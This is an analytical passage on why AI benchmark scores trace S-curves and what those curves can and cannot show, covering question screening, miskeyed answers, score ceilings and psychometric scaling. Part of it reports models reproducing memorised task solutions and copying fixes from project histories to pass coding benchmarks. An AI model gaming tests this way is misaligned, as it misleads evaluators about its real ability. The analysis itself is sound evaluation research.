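On a linear compute axis, the Gompertz formula has almost no slow start. With α at 0.155, the curve is steepest when the score is only 0.06 percent, and after that, each extra unit of compute raises the score by less than the one before. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase in compute, which stretches out the early part of the curve and produces the familiar S.

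A chart against time has the same shape as the chart against log compute only if compute grows by a constant factor each year, because each year then covers the same distance along the log-compute axis. If developers added the same number of operations every year, the time chart would have the shape of the chart against compute on a linear scale and flatten much earlier. In the growth formula from the previous section, the growth of compute is part of a′(t), the rate at which the models improve.

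Fogelson and colleagues use estimates that the compute behind the largest models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, from a 3.0-fold rise in spending and a 1.36-fold improvement in hardware. Better algorithms multiply that by the equivalent of another 2.8, for a total of about 11.5-fold a year. With α at 0.155, a benchmark would then take 5.2 years to go from 20 to 80 percent. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, it would take 9.5 years, assuming the same items and the same relation between compute and score.

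Scores on real benchmarks can rise faster than this, as the earlier estimates for WeirdML (about three and a half years) and ARC-AGI (about sixteen months) suggest. The exponent for general text is apparently too low for such tests, or the growth figures leave out some of the progress, such as training aimed at reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics results are consistent with this. For models with 13 billion parameters, their estimate of the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of these gains may still be due to compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text.

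A change in spending could also bend a curve in the middle. If spending stopped growing just as a benchmark reached 50 percent, the next 30 points would take about five and a half years instead of three, on the same assumptions. On a chart of scores by date, the line would flatten well below the ceiling, even though each tenfold increase in compute still raised the score by as many points as before.

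## Why new tests start near zero and often cannot reach 100 percent

The case for expecting S-curves assumed that test-makers release a benchmark when the best current models score near its floor. The makers of several of the best-known recent tests deliberately brought this about by looking for questions that models fail. This can also lower the highest achievable score, because models usually fail questions whose official answers are wrong, which makes those questions more likely to be included.

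### Choosing questions that models fail

The most direct method is to try each question on existing models and discard the ones they solve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to build a test of 2,500 questions in over a hundred academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, with a $500,000 prize pool as an incentive. Each question first went to four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), and to two more if it had no image. Every model had to fail a question that asked for a short written answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models to human reviewers, who chose the final set.

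FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, relied more on its writers' judgement. For Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat in 2025. Each was to bring a problem that used a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in nearby fields to make it resistant to the strategies AI models were using. The judges choosing the best problem were asked to consider, among other things, how long they expected each one to remain unsolved by AI.

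Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, selected their puzzles by testing people rather than models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A puzzle was kept only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. The puzzles are hard for AI because of how they were written. In a 2020 competition on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, 49 percent of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one team, mostly by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs. The new puzzles therefore combine several rules, or make each step depend on the result of the one before. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53 percent on the old test and 3 percent on the new one. Chollet and colleagues advise against treating scores below 5 percent as meaningful.

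For its successor, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an in-house studio built small games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level. The developers also tried pressing buttons at random, and generally required that this win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

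The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 pushes early scores down further. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model takes a actions, the model's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25 percent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 percent. Later levels also count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that finished the first two levels of every such game, using twice the human number of actions, would score 5 percent, even though it had completed 40 percent of the levels. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

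### The rebound after screening

A model that fails a question once may solve it the next time. Suppose test-makers start with 1,000 candidate questions, of which a model always solves 600, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. The model tries each question once and solves about 700, and the makers keep the 300 or so that it failed. About 100 of those are questions it solves half the time. When the same model takes the finished test, it will solve about 50 of them and score about 17 percent, even though it has not improved.

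Screening with several models shrinks this rebound but doesn't remove it. If six models each have a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their results are independent, all six will miss it less than 2 percent of the time, so it will rarely stay in the test. If each has a 10 percent chance, all six will miss it 53 percent of the time. The finished test therefore contains many questions that the models occasionally get right.

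The four main models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam later scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on it. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to chance and multiple-choice guessing, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Repeated runs on FrontierMath show how much chance can affect scores on hard problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of high-compute runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted the Tier 4 problems twice. It solved six of 48 each time, but only four of the same problems in both runs. If Epoch AI had dropped the six problems solved in the first run, the second run would have scored 2 out of 42, or about 5 percent.

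Screening also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, o1 scored 7.8 percent and o3-mini scored 13.4 percent. Some of that gap may exist because the screen removed questions that o1 could solve but kept any that only o3-mini could solve.

Screening out the questions that a current model can solve can remove the slow start of an S-curve. Take the bell-shaped spread of difficulty from the earlier example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and suppose that models solve exactly the questions below their ability. If the test-makers screen with a model of ability 10, they throw out the easier half of the questions, and that model scores 0. Models with abilities of 11, 12, 13 and 14 score 38, 68, 87 and 95 percent. The first gain is the largest because many of the remaining questions are just beyond the screening model's ability.

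On a chart that includes older models, this curve stays flat at zero, then abruptly starts to rise. Scores rise slowly after release only if few of the test's questions are just beyond what current models can do, which is more likely if its writers aim for much harder questions.

### Tests that start above zero

Some tests have a floor well above zero. On a multiple-choice test with n options per question, guessing gives a score of g = 1/n on average. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores

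g + (1 − g)k.

When each question has four options, random guessing scores 25 percent on average, so the S-curve has to fit between 25 and 100 percent. A model that can answer a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest scores 40 percent on average. Guessing also adds noise. On a test of 100 such questions, a model that guesses every answer will usually score between 17 and 33 percent.

Even Humanity's Last Exam has a guessing floor. About 24 percent of its questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so random guessing on those could earn up to 4.8 percent overall. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, which may be worse than guessing. A score below chance is possible because the screen tended to keep multiple-choice questions on which the models had chosen wrong options.

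Other tests begin above zero because nobody chose their tasks for being too hard for current models. SWE-bench Pro, which takes its programming tasks from the history of real software projects, has a curve with no flat start. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on its 731 public tasks in eight months.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, had a flat stretch, but well above zero. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 20 percent using program search. By early 2024, the record was only about 34 percent, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Tests written to challenge current models tend to start near zero, but this pattern is less reliable for tests assembled from existing material or tests with an unexpected shortcut.

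### Wrong answers and broken tasks

If a fraction w of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 1 − w, and the curve will flatten there.

Screening makes this problem worse, especially as models improve. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and the screening models solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The makers keep 196 sound questions and probably all 20 bad ones, since a correct answer to a miskeyed question counts as a failure. The share of wrong keys has risen from 2 to 9 percent. If the models could solve 95 percent of the sound questions, only 49 of those would remain, and the share of wrong keys would rise to 29 percent.

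The expert reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the official answer an estimated 15.4 percent of the time. On a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18 percent, or 25 percent if a single expert's dissent counted as disagreement. Disagreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, because in several cases one reviewer knew a crucial fact, such as a finding in a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The highest achievable score is probably below 100 percent, but it's hard to say by how much.

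FrontierMath turned out to have more errors than this. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If each of those errors would have caused a right answer to be marked wrong, the ceiling on the original Tier 4 was about 62 percent. The real ceiling was probably somewhat higher, because an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

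Programming tests can reject correct work even without an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems to weed out unfair ones.

Progress later slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4 percent of those tasks seriously flawed. One task's tests require a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that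 uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description didn't request.

These 82 flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that only writes correct code could score at most about 84 percent. If all the successes were on sound tasks, the rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent means the models' failure rate on those tasks fell from about 10 to 3 percent, a large improvement that looked like a slowdown. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent would hide this improvement and distort log-odds and forecasts. But the calculation depends on the successes being genuine, and OpenAI found evidence that some weren't.

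### Scores above the ceiling

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added it around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of some original tasks or their solutions, which had evidently been in their training data.

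A success on a task that nobody could solve from its description is therefore a warning sign. So is a best score on a whole test that is higher than the share of sound tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, seems to have such a score.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks, as did human engineers, with five engineers per task. The agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

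If every broken task rejected correct solutions, the ceiling would be about 73 percent by the agents' count and 66 percent by the engineers', both below the best score of 80.3 percent. But some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem with 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks by the agents' count and 9.4 percent by the engineers'. Counting those tasks as passable raises both ceilings to roughly 76 percent, which is still below the best score.

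Copying may account for some of the excess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A model might also guess the name that a strict test requires.

Or the estimated ceiling could be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set by one person, who judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76 and 85 percent, so a score of 80.3 percent could be possible without cheating. A score slightly above one estimate of the ceiling is therefore a reason to inspect the individual successes, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2's 31 tasks.

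### Which benchmarks show a complete S?

The table gives selected frontier scores, in percent, for the tests discussed so far. The later scores in each series often come from a different kind of system than the first.

| Benchmark | Scores | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6 (July 2025), 13 (later in 2025), 48 (May 2026), 97.6 (September 2026) | Bottom to top, on two versions of the test |
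| ARC-AGI-1 | 20 (2020), 34 (early 2024), 88 (late 2024), 97.5 (July 2026) | Long stall, then climb and top |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 (May 2025), 24 (2025 competition) | Start of the climb |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 (March 2026), 30 (July 2026), 63 (September 2026) | Bottom and middle |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8 (early 2025), 25 (mid-2025) | Start of the climb |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23 to 80 (over eight months) | Middle and perhaps top |
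| SWE-bench Verified | 75 to 81 (six months to February 2026) | Top |

FrontierMath Tier 4 comes closest to a complete S-curve. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives a best score of 6.3 percent in July 2025, from OpenAI's o4-mini. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5 percent. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

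The steepest part of this curve spans the switch to the corrected version of the test. If the original ceiling was 62 percent, a system that scored 48 percent in May had solved about 77 percent of the sound problems, and it might have scored about the same on the corrected test without getting any better. On these assumptions, more than half of the rise from 48 to 97.6 percent came from repairing the test. This is an upper estimate, since the original ceiling may have been higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in mathematical ability, but the repair makes that increase hard to interpret.

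OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro, since five of the eight problems it solved in its two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. The same check would be worth making for GPT-6 Astra.

On ARC-AGI-1, the record eventually climbed from its long stall to near 100 percent, but the curve isn't a simple S. The 88 percent score came from a preview version of o3 that used an estimated $20,000 of computing per puzzle, while a version OpenAI later released scored 53 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 97.5 percent for that model. The rise may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes Google's Gemini 3 using the test's colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the numbering or the test's name. The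 test's developers suspect that models trained on many puzzles like those in the first two versions.

The 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is the winning score from a public competition, achieved with a model of only 4 billion parameters. It isn't the record for commercial models, so it can't show how far scores on the test have risen.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. On one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a harness and 97.1 percent with a specially built one. On another game, it scored 0 both ways. The table therefore uses only comparable results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* gives the July figure, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7 percent for Astra on the standard harness. The scoring rule squares efficiency, so steady gains in efficiency would by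 themselves make scores rise slowly at first and then faster.

The second figure for Humanity's Last Exam is for xAI's Grok 4 on a subset without images, and *ReThinker* (2026) reports it secondhand. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025.

### Which designs saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. They also examined whether design choices affect how soon a benchmark saturates. They drew mainly on benchmarks that large developers had used in reports between 2022 and 2025, and added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. The oldest was nearly ten years old.

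Age and test size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the study calculates its saturation index. Larger tests have less noise, so the same scores produce a lower index. If the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best scores 93, the index is 0.97 for a test of 100 questions and 0.70 for one of 10,000.

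Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests that require models to write an answer were about as saturated as tests with fixed options. Tests generated from templates didn't differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping questions private didn't appear to help either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

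Of the features that might protect a benchmark from saturation, expert curation has the best evidence. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.5 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI suggests that this resistance was also temporary. Tests with documented flaws, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more often saturated than other tests. But they were also nearly two years older on average, so the study can't show whether the flaws caused the saturation or people had just had longer to find them.

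## What the shape of a single curve cannot show

Suppose a benchmark has none of these faults. Its answer key is correct, guessing doesn't help, and no model has seen the questions in training. In seven successive years, the best models score 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent, a smooth S-curve. Even then, we can't tell from the curve whether the models improved steadily, faster and faster, or more and more slowly.

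### Three scales for the same scores

The odds of a right answer are the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 50 percent means odds of 1, and 88 percent means odds of about 7.4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. The table gives the seven scores on both scales and on a third, −e^(−x/2).

| Year | Score (percent) | Log-odds, x | Odds, e^x | −e^(−x/2) |
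|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −3 | 0.05 | −4.48 |
| 1 | 12 | −2 | 0.14 | −2.72 |
| 2 | 27 | −1 | 0.37 | −1.65 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 73 | 1 | 2.7 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 88 | 2 | 7.4 | −0.37 |
| 6 | 95 | 3 | 20.1 | −0.22 |

Measured in log-odds, ability rises by one unit every year. In odds, it multiplies by about 2.7 every year, and the last year's gain is bigger than all the earlier gains combined. On the third scale, each year's gain is about 61 percent of the one before, and ability can never pass zero, so the models seem to be approaching a limit.

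All three scales rank the models in the same order. They also fit the scores equally well, provided that we relabel the difficulty of the test to match. With a for ability and d for difficulty, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))) on the log-odds scale,

a/(a + d) on the odds scale, and

1/(1 + (a/d)²) on the third.

A second test that is harder by two units of log-odds has a difficulty of 2 on the first scale, 7.4 on the second and −0.37 on the third. All three formulas predict that the model from year 3 will score 12 percent on it. The formulas agree for every model and every test, so the three scales fit any set of scores equally well.

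The formula for the third scale is hardly more complicated than the other two, though the scale may look contrived. The first formula subtracts difficulty from ability, and the other two use the ratio between them. People may prefer subtraction because it is convenient, but its convenience isn't evidence of how fast the models improved.

### Lord's rescaled ability

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, met this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Frederic Lord (1975) examined six sets of real test data using the usual logistic curves. In all six, harder questions tended to have steeper curves, which he considered an unpleasant complication. He removed this pattern by stretching the ability scale at the top and compressing it at the bottom. Stretching the scale makes a curve shallower, so the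 hard questions lost their extra steepness.

Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives one of Lord's transformations. Apart from a constant multiplier, it replaces an ability of θ with

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³.

The four one-unit steps from −2 to 2 on the old scale become steps of about 0.69, 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05 on the new one. A pupil who improved at a constant rate on the old scale would therefore speed up on the new one, with the last step about three times as large as the first. For any given pupil and question, both scales give the same chance of a correct answer. Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring" the old scale.

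Ballou is interested in this because some American school systems judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise, and such comparisons need equal units. He finds that some psychometricians consider ability scores an interval scale, others trust only the order of the scores, and others regard ability as a convenient summary of the data, with no true scale to discover.

He also sets out conditions that could justify an interval scale. A test-taker with a better chance than another on one item must have a better chance on every item. There must also be regular trade-offs between people and items. In the simplest case, moving to the next more able person exactly offsets moving to the next harder item, all along the scale. If conditions of this kind hold, we can assign numbers to people and items so that adding a person's number to an item's number puts the chances of success in the right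 order. We can then change only the zero and the unit of the scale.

Ballou thinks these conditions are hard to confirm even for school tests with many pupils. Checking them requires the chances of success for many combinations of test-taker and item, which a single curve of benchmark percentages doesn't contain. The conditions also don't fully settle the matter, because we still have to choose to combine ability and difficulty by addition. The odds scale describes the same regular data by dividing one by the other.

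### Pass marks in American schools

The American education law No Child Left Behind gave this problem practical consequences. Each state had to choose a pass mark and report the percentage of pupils above it, whom it called "proficient". Schools with too few proficient pupils faced sanctions. In *The problem with “proficiency”*, the education researcher Andrew Ho (2008) criticised these percentages. (He is not the Ho who led the *Rosetta Stone* paper.) According to Education Week's (2008) summary, he argued that choosing a different pass mark can make a trend in the percentage proficient grow, shrink or even change direction.

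Suppose pupils' scores in two states follow the same bell curve, and every pupil improves by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the first state's pass mark is at the old average, the share of pupils above it rises from 50 to 58 percent. If the second state's pass mark is 1.5 standard deviations higher, the share rises from 7 to 10 percent. The second state reports a smaller gain for the same progress because fewer of its pupils were close to the pass mark.

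When pupils improve unequally, the share who pass can rise or fall depending on where the pass mark is. If the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation and the spread of scores grows by 30 percent, the share passing falls from 69 to 68 percent with a pass mark half a standard deviation below the old average, but rises from 16 to 24 percent with a mark one standard deviation above it. Something similar happened in New York's 2008 test results. Education Week reported that the average score of eighth-graders rose while the share who were proficient fell by 0.9 percentage points. In fifth grade the share rose by 9.5 points, which the article attributed to where the pass mark fell among the pupils' scores.

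A benchmark works the same way, except that a model's ability moves past a fixed set of items instead of a state's pupils moving past a fixed pass mark.

The position of the pass mark also affects comparisons between two groups. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, cite a proof by Paul Holland that, for two groups with bell-shaped score distributions, the gap in pass rates is largest when the pass mark is midway between their most common scores and shrinks towards zero as the mark moves to either extreme. For the same reason, two AI models can be 40 points apart on one benchmark and two points apart on another that is much easier or much harder. Comparing average scores instead of pass rates doesn't remove the problem because, as Ho and Reardon point out, stretching the scale changes the averages and the gaps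 between them.

### Stalls, accelerations and zeros

In the last three years of our imaginary benchmark, the record rises by 23, 15 and 7 points. These gains don't justify concluding either that AI progress slowed by two-thirds or that it continued as before, because the answer depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale there was no slowdown, and on the odds scale these were the three best years so far. On the third scale, the models improved less each year.

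The steep middle of the curve leads to the opposite mistake. From year 0 to year 3, the record rises by 7, then 15, then 23 points a year, as if progress had tripled in speed. The mistake is easy to make because developers keep releasing new benchmarks on which scores start near the floor. People who follow only the newest tests will often see scores taking off, even though the same models' scores may be levelling off on older tests in the same year.

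A score near zero also does not prove that a model lacks ability. If a model fails all 100 items on a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, since a model with that rate would fail every item about 5 percent of the time. In log-odds, the model is probably below about −3.5, but it could be at −4, one good year of progress away from visible success, or at −10.

Similar low scores can hide large differences between models in practice too. *EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, introduces 134 long tasks on which AI agents can work for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and receiving feedback. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which models' first attempts scored about the same, an average of 7 points out of 100. Over two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI model released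 seven months earlier.

*EdgeBench* uses these gains to measure learning speed, which it reports doubles about every three months. This is a fair description of the points gained. But to conclude that the newer model actually learns eight times as fast, we would need a point to represent the same amount of learning anywhere on the scale. The doubling also can't go on for long, because a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

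### The Y-axis problem

A general version of this criticism is called the Y-axis problem. The choice of items stretches some parts of a benchmark's scale and compresses others, as in the earlier 100-item example, but people who look for turning points in a chart of scores, or compare its slopes, assume that the vertical axis has natural units. We would need to undo the distortion to recover the trend in ability, and usually nobody knows how the scale is distorted.

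FrontierMath's first three tiers originally held 300 problems, and a model that solves half of them isn't halfway to automating mathematics. Suppose a new model solves 60 more problems than the previous one, which raises the score by 20 percentage points. Its developers may have found a training method that improves mathematical reasoning in general, or the 60 problems may all need one technique that the earlier model lacked. These explanations lead to very different predictions about the next model, and we can only choose between them by looking at which problems the new model solved.

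Benchmark percentages often rank models correctly, but this depends on stronger models solving more or less everything that weaker ones solve. Imagine that one model solves 60 percent of the first three tiers and 6 percent of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, while another solves 40 percent and 20 percent. The first leads on the whole collection, by 52 to 37 percent, but the second would lead if Tier 4 counted for more than about 59 percent of the total. Ballou writes that, except in special circumstances, the number of right answers isn't even an ordinal scale of achievement when questions differ in difficulty. A ranking is safest when it also holds within the parts of the test, because a model with a large lead in every tier and subject would stay ahead however the parts were weighted.

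Another reply is that percentages mark milestones. Stretching the scale doesn't change the date on which a model first solved half the items or one particular problem, or how many months one developer took to match another's score. This is correct as long as the test and its scoring stay the same, but it doesn't support claims about how fast models improve. If models take a year to go from 50 to 73 percent and another year to go from 73 to 88, we know when they reached each score but not whether they improved by the same amount each year.

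Exam percentages are reasonably good at sorting applicants into jobs because people who do well on an exam also tend to do well at related work. Some people cite this in defense of percentage scores for models, but a language model can have a very different mix of strengths, so the link has to be shown separately for models. Sorting also requires only the order of the scores. Reporting the share of people a model beats, instead of the share of questions it answers correctly, gives the result a clearer meaning, but Ballou lists percentiles among the scores that lack equal units.

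The most successful reply applies when the items are a fair sample of work that someone wants done. Suppose an insurer draws 1,000 claims at random from last year's files, and a model's success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent. Those 20 points represent a fifth of the claims, as would the next 20. Here the percentage itself is what matters, as it was in the example of households with refrigerators. If the curve flattens near 100 percent, the insurer learns that few claims remain for people to handle.

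For this to work, the test must sample a definite body of work, and a pass must mean that the insurer would accept the result. Each item must also count in proportion to its value. If the hardest 5 percent of claims account for half of the insurer's costs, the last five points matter as much as the first 95. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam don't meet the sampling condition, because their makers removed the questions that models could answer. Even a perfect sample wouldn't show how fast the models' ability is growing, because the insurer's curve would still bend wherever claims of a given difficulty were common or rare.

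### EdgeBench's law of growth

A good fit to an S-curve can also tempt people to infer the process that produced it. The main claim of *EdgeBench* is of this kind, though its horizontal axis shows the hours an agent has spent on a task, not the date of a model's release. The researchers ran five models three times on each task for 12 hours and recorded the best score so far. Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's scores closely followed

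S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and β is the steepness. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of time on the horizontal axis. It accounted for at least 99.7 percent of the variation in every model's average curve.

To explain the shape, the researchers picture each task as a network of small units of score. Units that the agent has already unlocked help it to unlock their neighbours, as when a working data loader makes it possible to test the next part of a program. If y is the unlocked share and the units are thoroughly interconnected, progress depends on the number of links between unlocked and locked units, which is roughly proportional to y(1 − y). The researchers add an argument for using the logarithm of time: if each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search, the difficulty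 it can reach grows with log t. Together, these assumptions give

dy/d(ln t) = βy(1 − y),

and the solution of that equation is the logistic curve.

But every logistic curve obeys this equation, whatever produced it. If each unit's fixed solution time replaces a farm's size, David's model of the reaper gives exactly the same curve, even though no unit helps any other. Once we know the curve is logistic, we therefore learn nothing more from finding that growth is proportional to y(1 − y).

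The logistic curve also fits the data only slightly better than other S-curves. Its typical error was 0.390 points on the 100-point scale, against 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for three other S-curves and 0.717 for a straight line in log time. The researchers conclude that the data support an S-shape more than any particular formula, and they give the mechanism as a reason for preferring the logistic curve. That reason is legitimate if there is other evidence for the mechanism, but the close fit can't then be the main evidence for it.

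Averaging makes the fit less informative too. Scores on single tasks often stalled for hours and then jumped, and the curve became smooth only as the researchers averaged over more tasks. We would expect this if the units unlock one another, but also if each task were solved suddenly at its own time, because the average would then be the share of tasks solved so far.

*EdgeBench* includes an experiment that goes beyond curve-fitting. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time and keeping the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1. Extra chances to get lucky therefore can't explain all of the improvement, and keeping earlier work and feedback clearly helped. But the same gap would appear if some tasks need more than two hours of uninterrupted work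 and completing one part never makes another easier.

The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within one point. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the five models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth and twelfth hours.

Intervening in the process would be a more direct way to test the two explanations, which fit the original curve equally well. Suppose an agent has unlocked 10 percent of a task's units, and researchers give it finished solutions to others, chosen at random, until it has 50 percent. If the y(1 − y) rule describes the mechanism, progress should become nearly three times as fast, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 2.8 times 0.1 × 0.9. If each unit takes its own fixed time, progress should slow by almost half, because only 50 percent of the units remain instead of 90.

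Records of the order in which agents solve the parts of a task would also help. If the mechanism is right, new successes should cluster around the earlier ones they depend on. The researchers expect their law to fail on tasks with severe bottlenecks, so someone could choose such tasks in advance and check whether it does.

### Adding a harder test

A single benchmark curve does show which models did better on that test and when each score was first reached. If the difference between two scores is larger than the noise, the models differ in something that affects their scores. Groups of models can also be compared without assuming equal units. For school tests, Ho and Reardon recommend a statistic that uses only the order of the scores: the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. Applied to this year's and last year's models, it would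 have the same value on all three scales in the table. But once every new model beat every old one, it would stay at 100 percent regardless of the size of the improvement.

We learn more by giving the same models a harder test. If the seven imaginary models also take the test that is two units harder in log-odds, they should score about 1, 2, 5, 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. In the last year, the record rises by 23 points on this test, compared with only 7 on the old one. The harder test therefore shows a clear difference between the last two models, which looked nearly equal on the old test.

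If the last four models had instead scored 12, 27, 28 and 28 percent on the harder test, their late gains on the old one would seem not to carry over to harder problems. The models might have seen some of the old questions in training, or they might have reached a real limit in what the harder test requires. We would need more evidence to tell which, but scores from the old test alone would not have shown that there was a problem.

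A second test also lets us check the assumed formula. With only one test, we can assume that scores are a logistic function of ability and calculate abilities that fit any rising series of scores. The formula then defines ability, so no data could contradict it. Once those abilities are fixed, we can predict that scores on the second test will also follow a logistic curve, and that prediction could be wrong. If it holds for many tests, that is a reason to treat them as measuring something in common, which is the idea behind indexes that combine benchmarks. It still doesn't settle whether equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of ability, since the odds scale would pass the same checks.

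This works only if the two tests overlap in difficulty. GPT-4 scored near the ceiling on GSM8K and near the floor on the contest problems, which gives only a rough idea of how much harder the contest problems are. A third test, on which the same model scored 40 or 50 percent, would have connected the two.

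## Converting percentages to log-odds, error rates and other unbounded scales

To keep comparing models near the top of a test, people often replace the percentage with a number with no upper limit. The conversion keeps the ranking but changes the gaps between scores, so it can't show how fast ability really grew. It can still make scores easier to forecast, and for some purposes the new number is the one that matters.

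### Three ways to stretch a percentage

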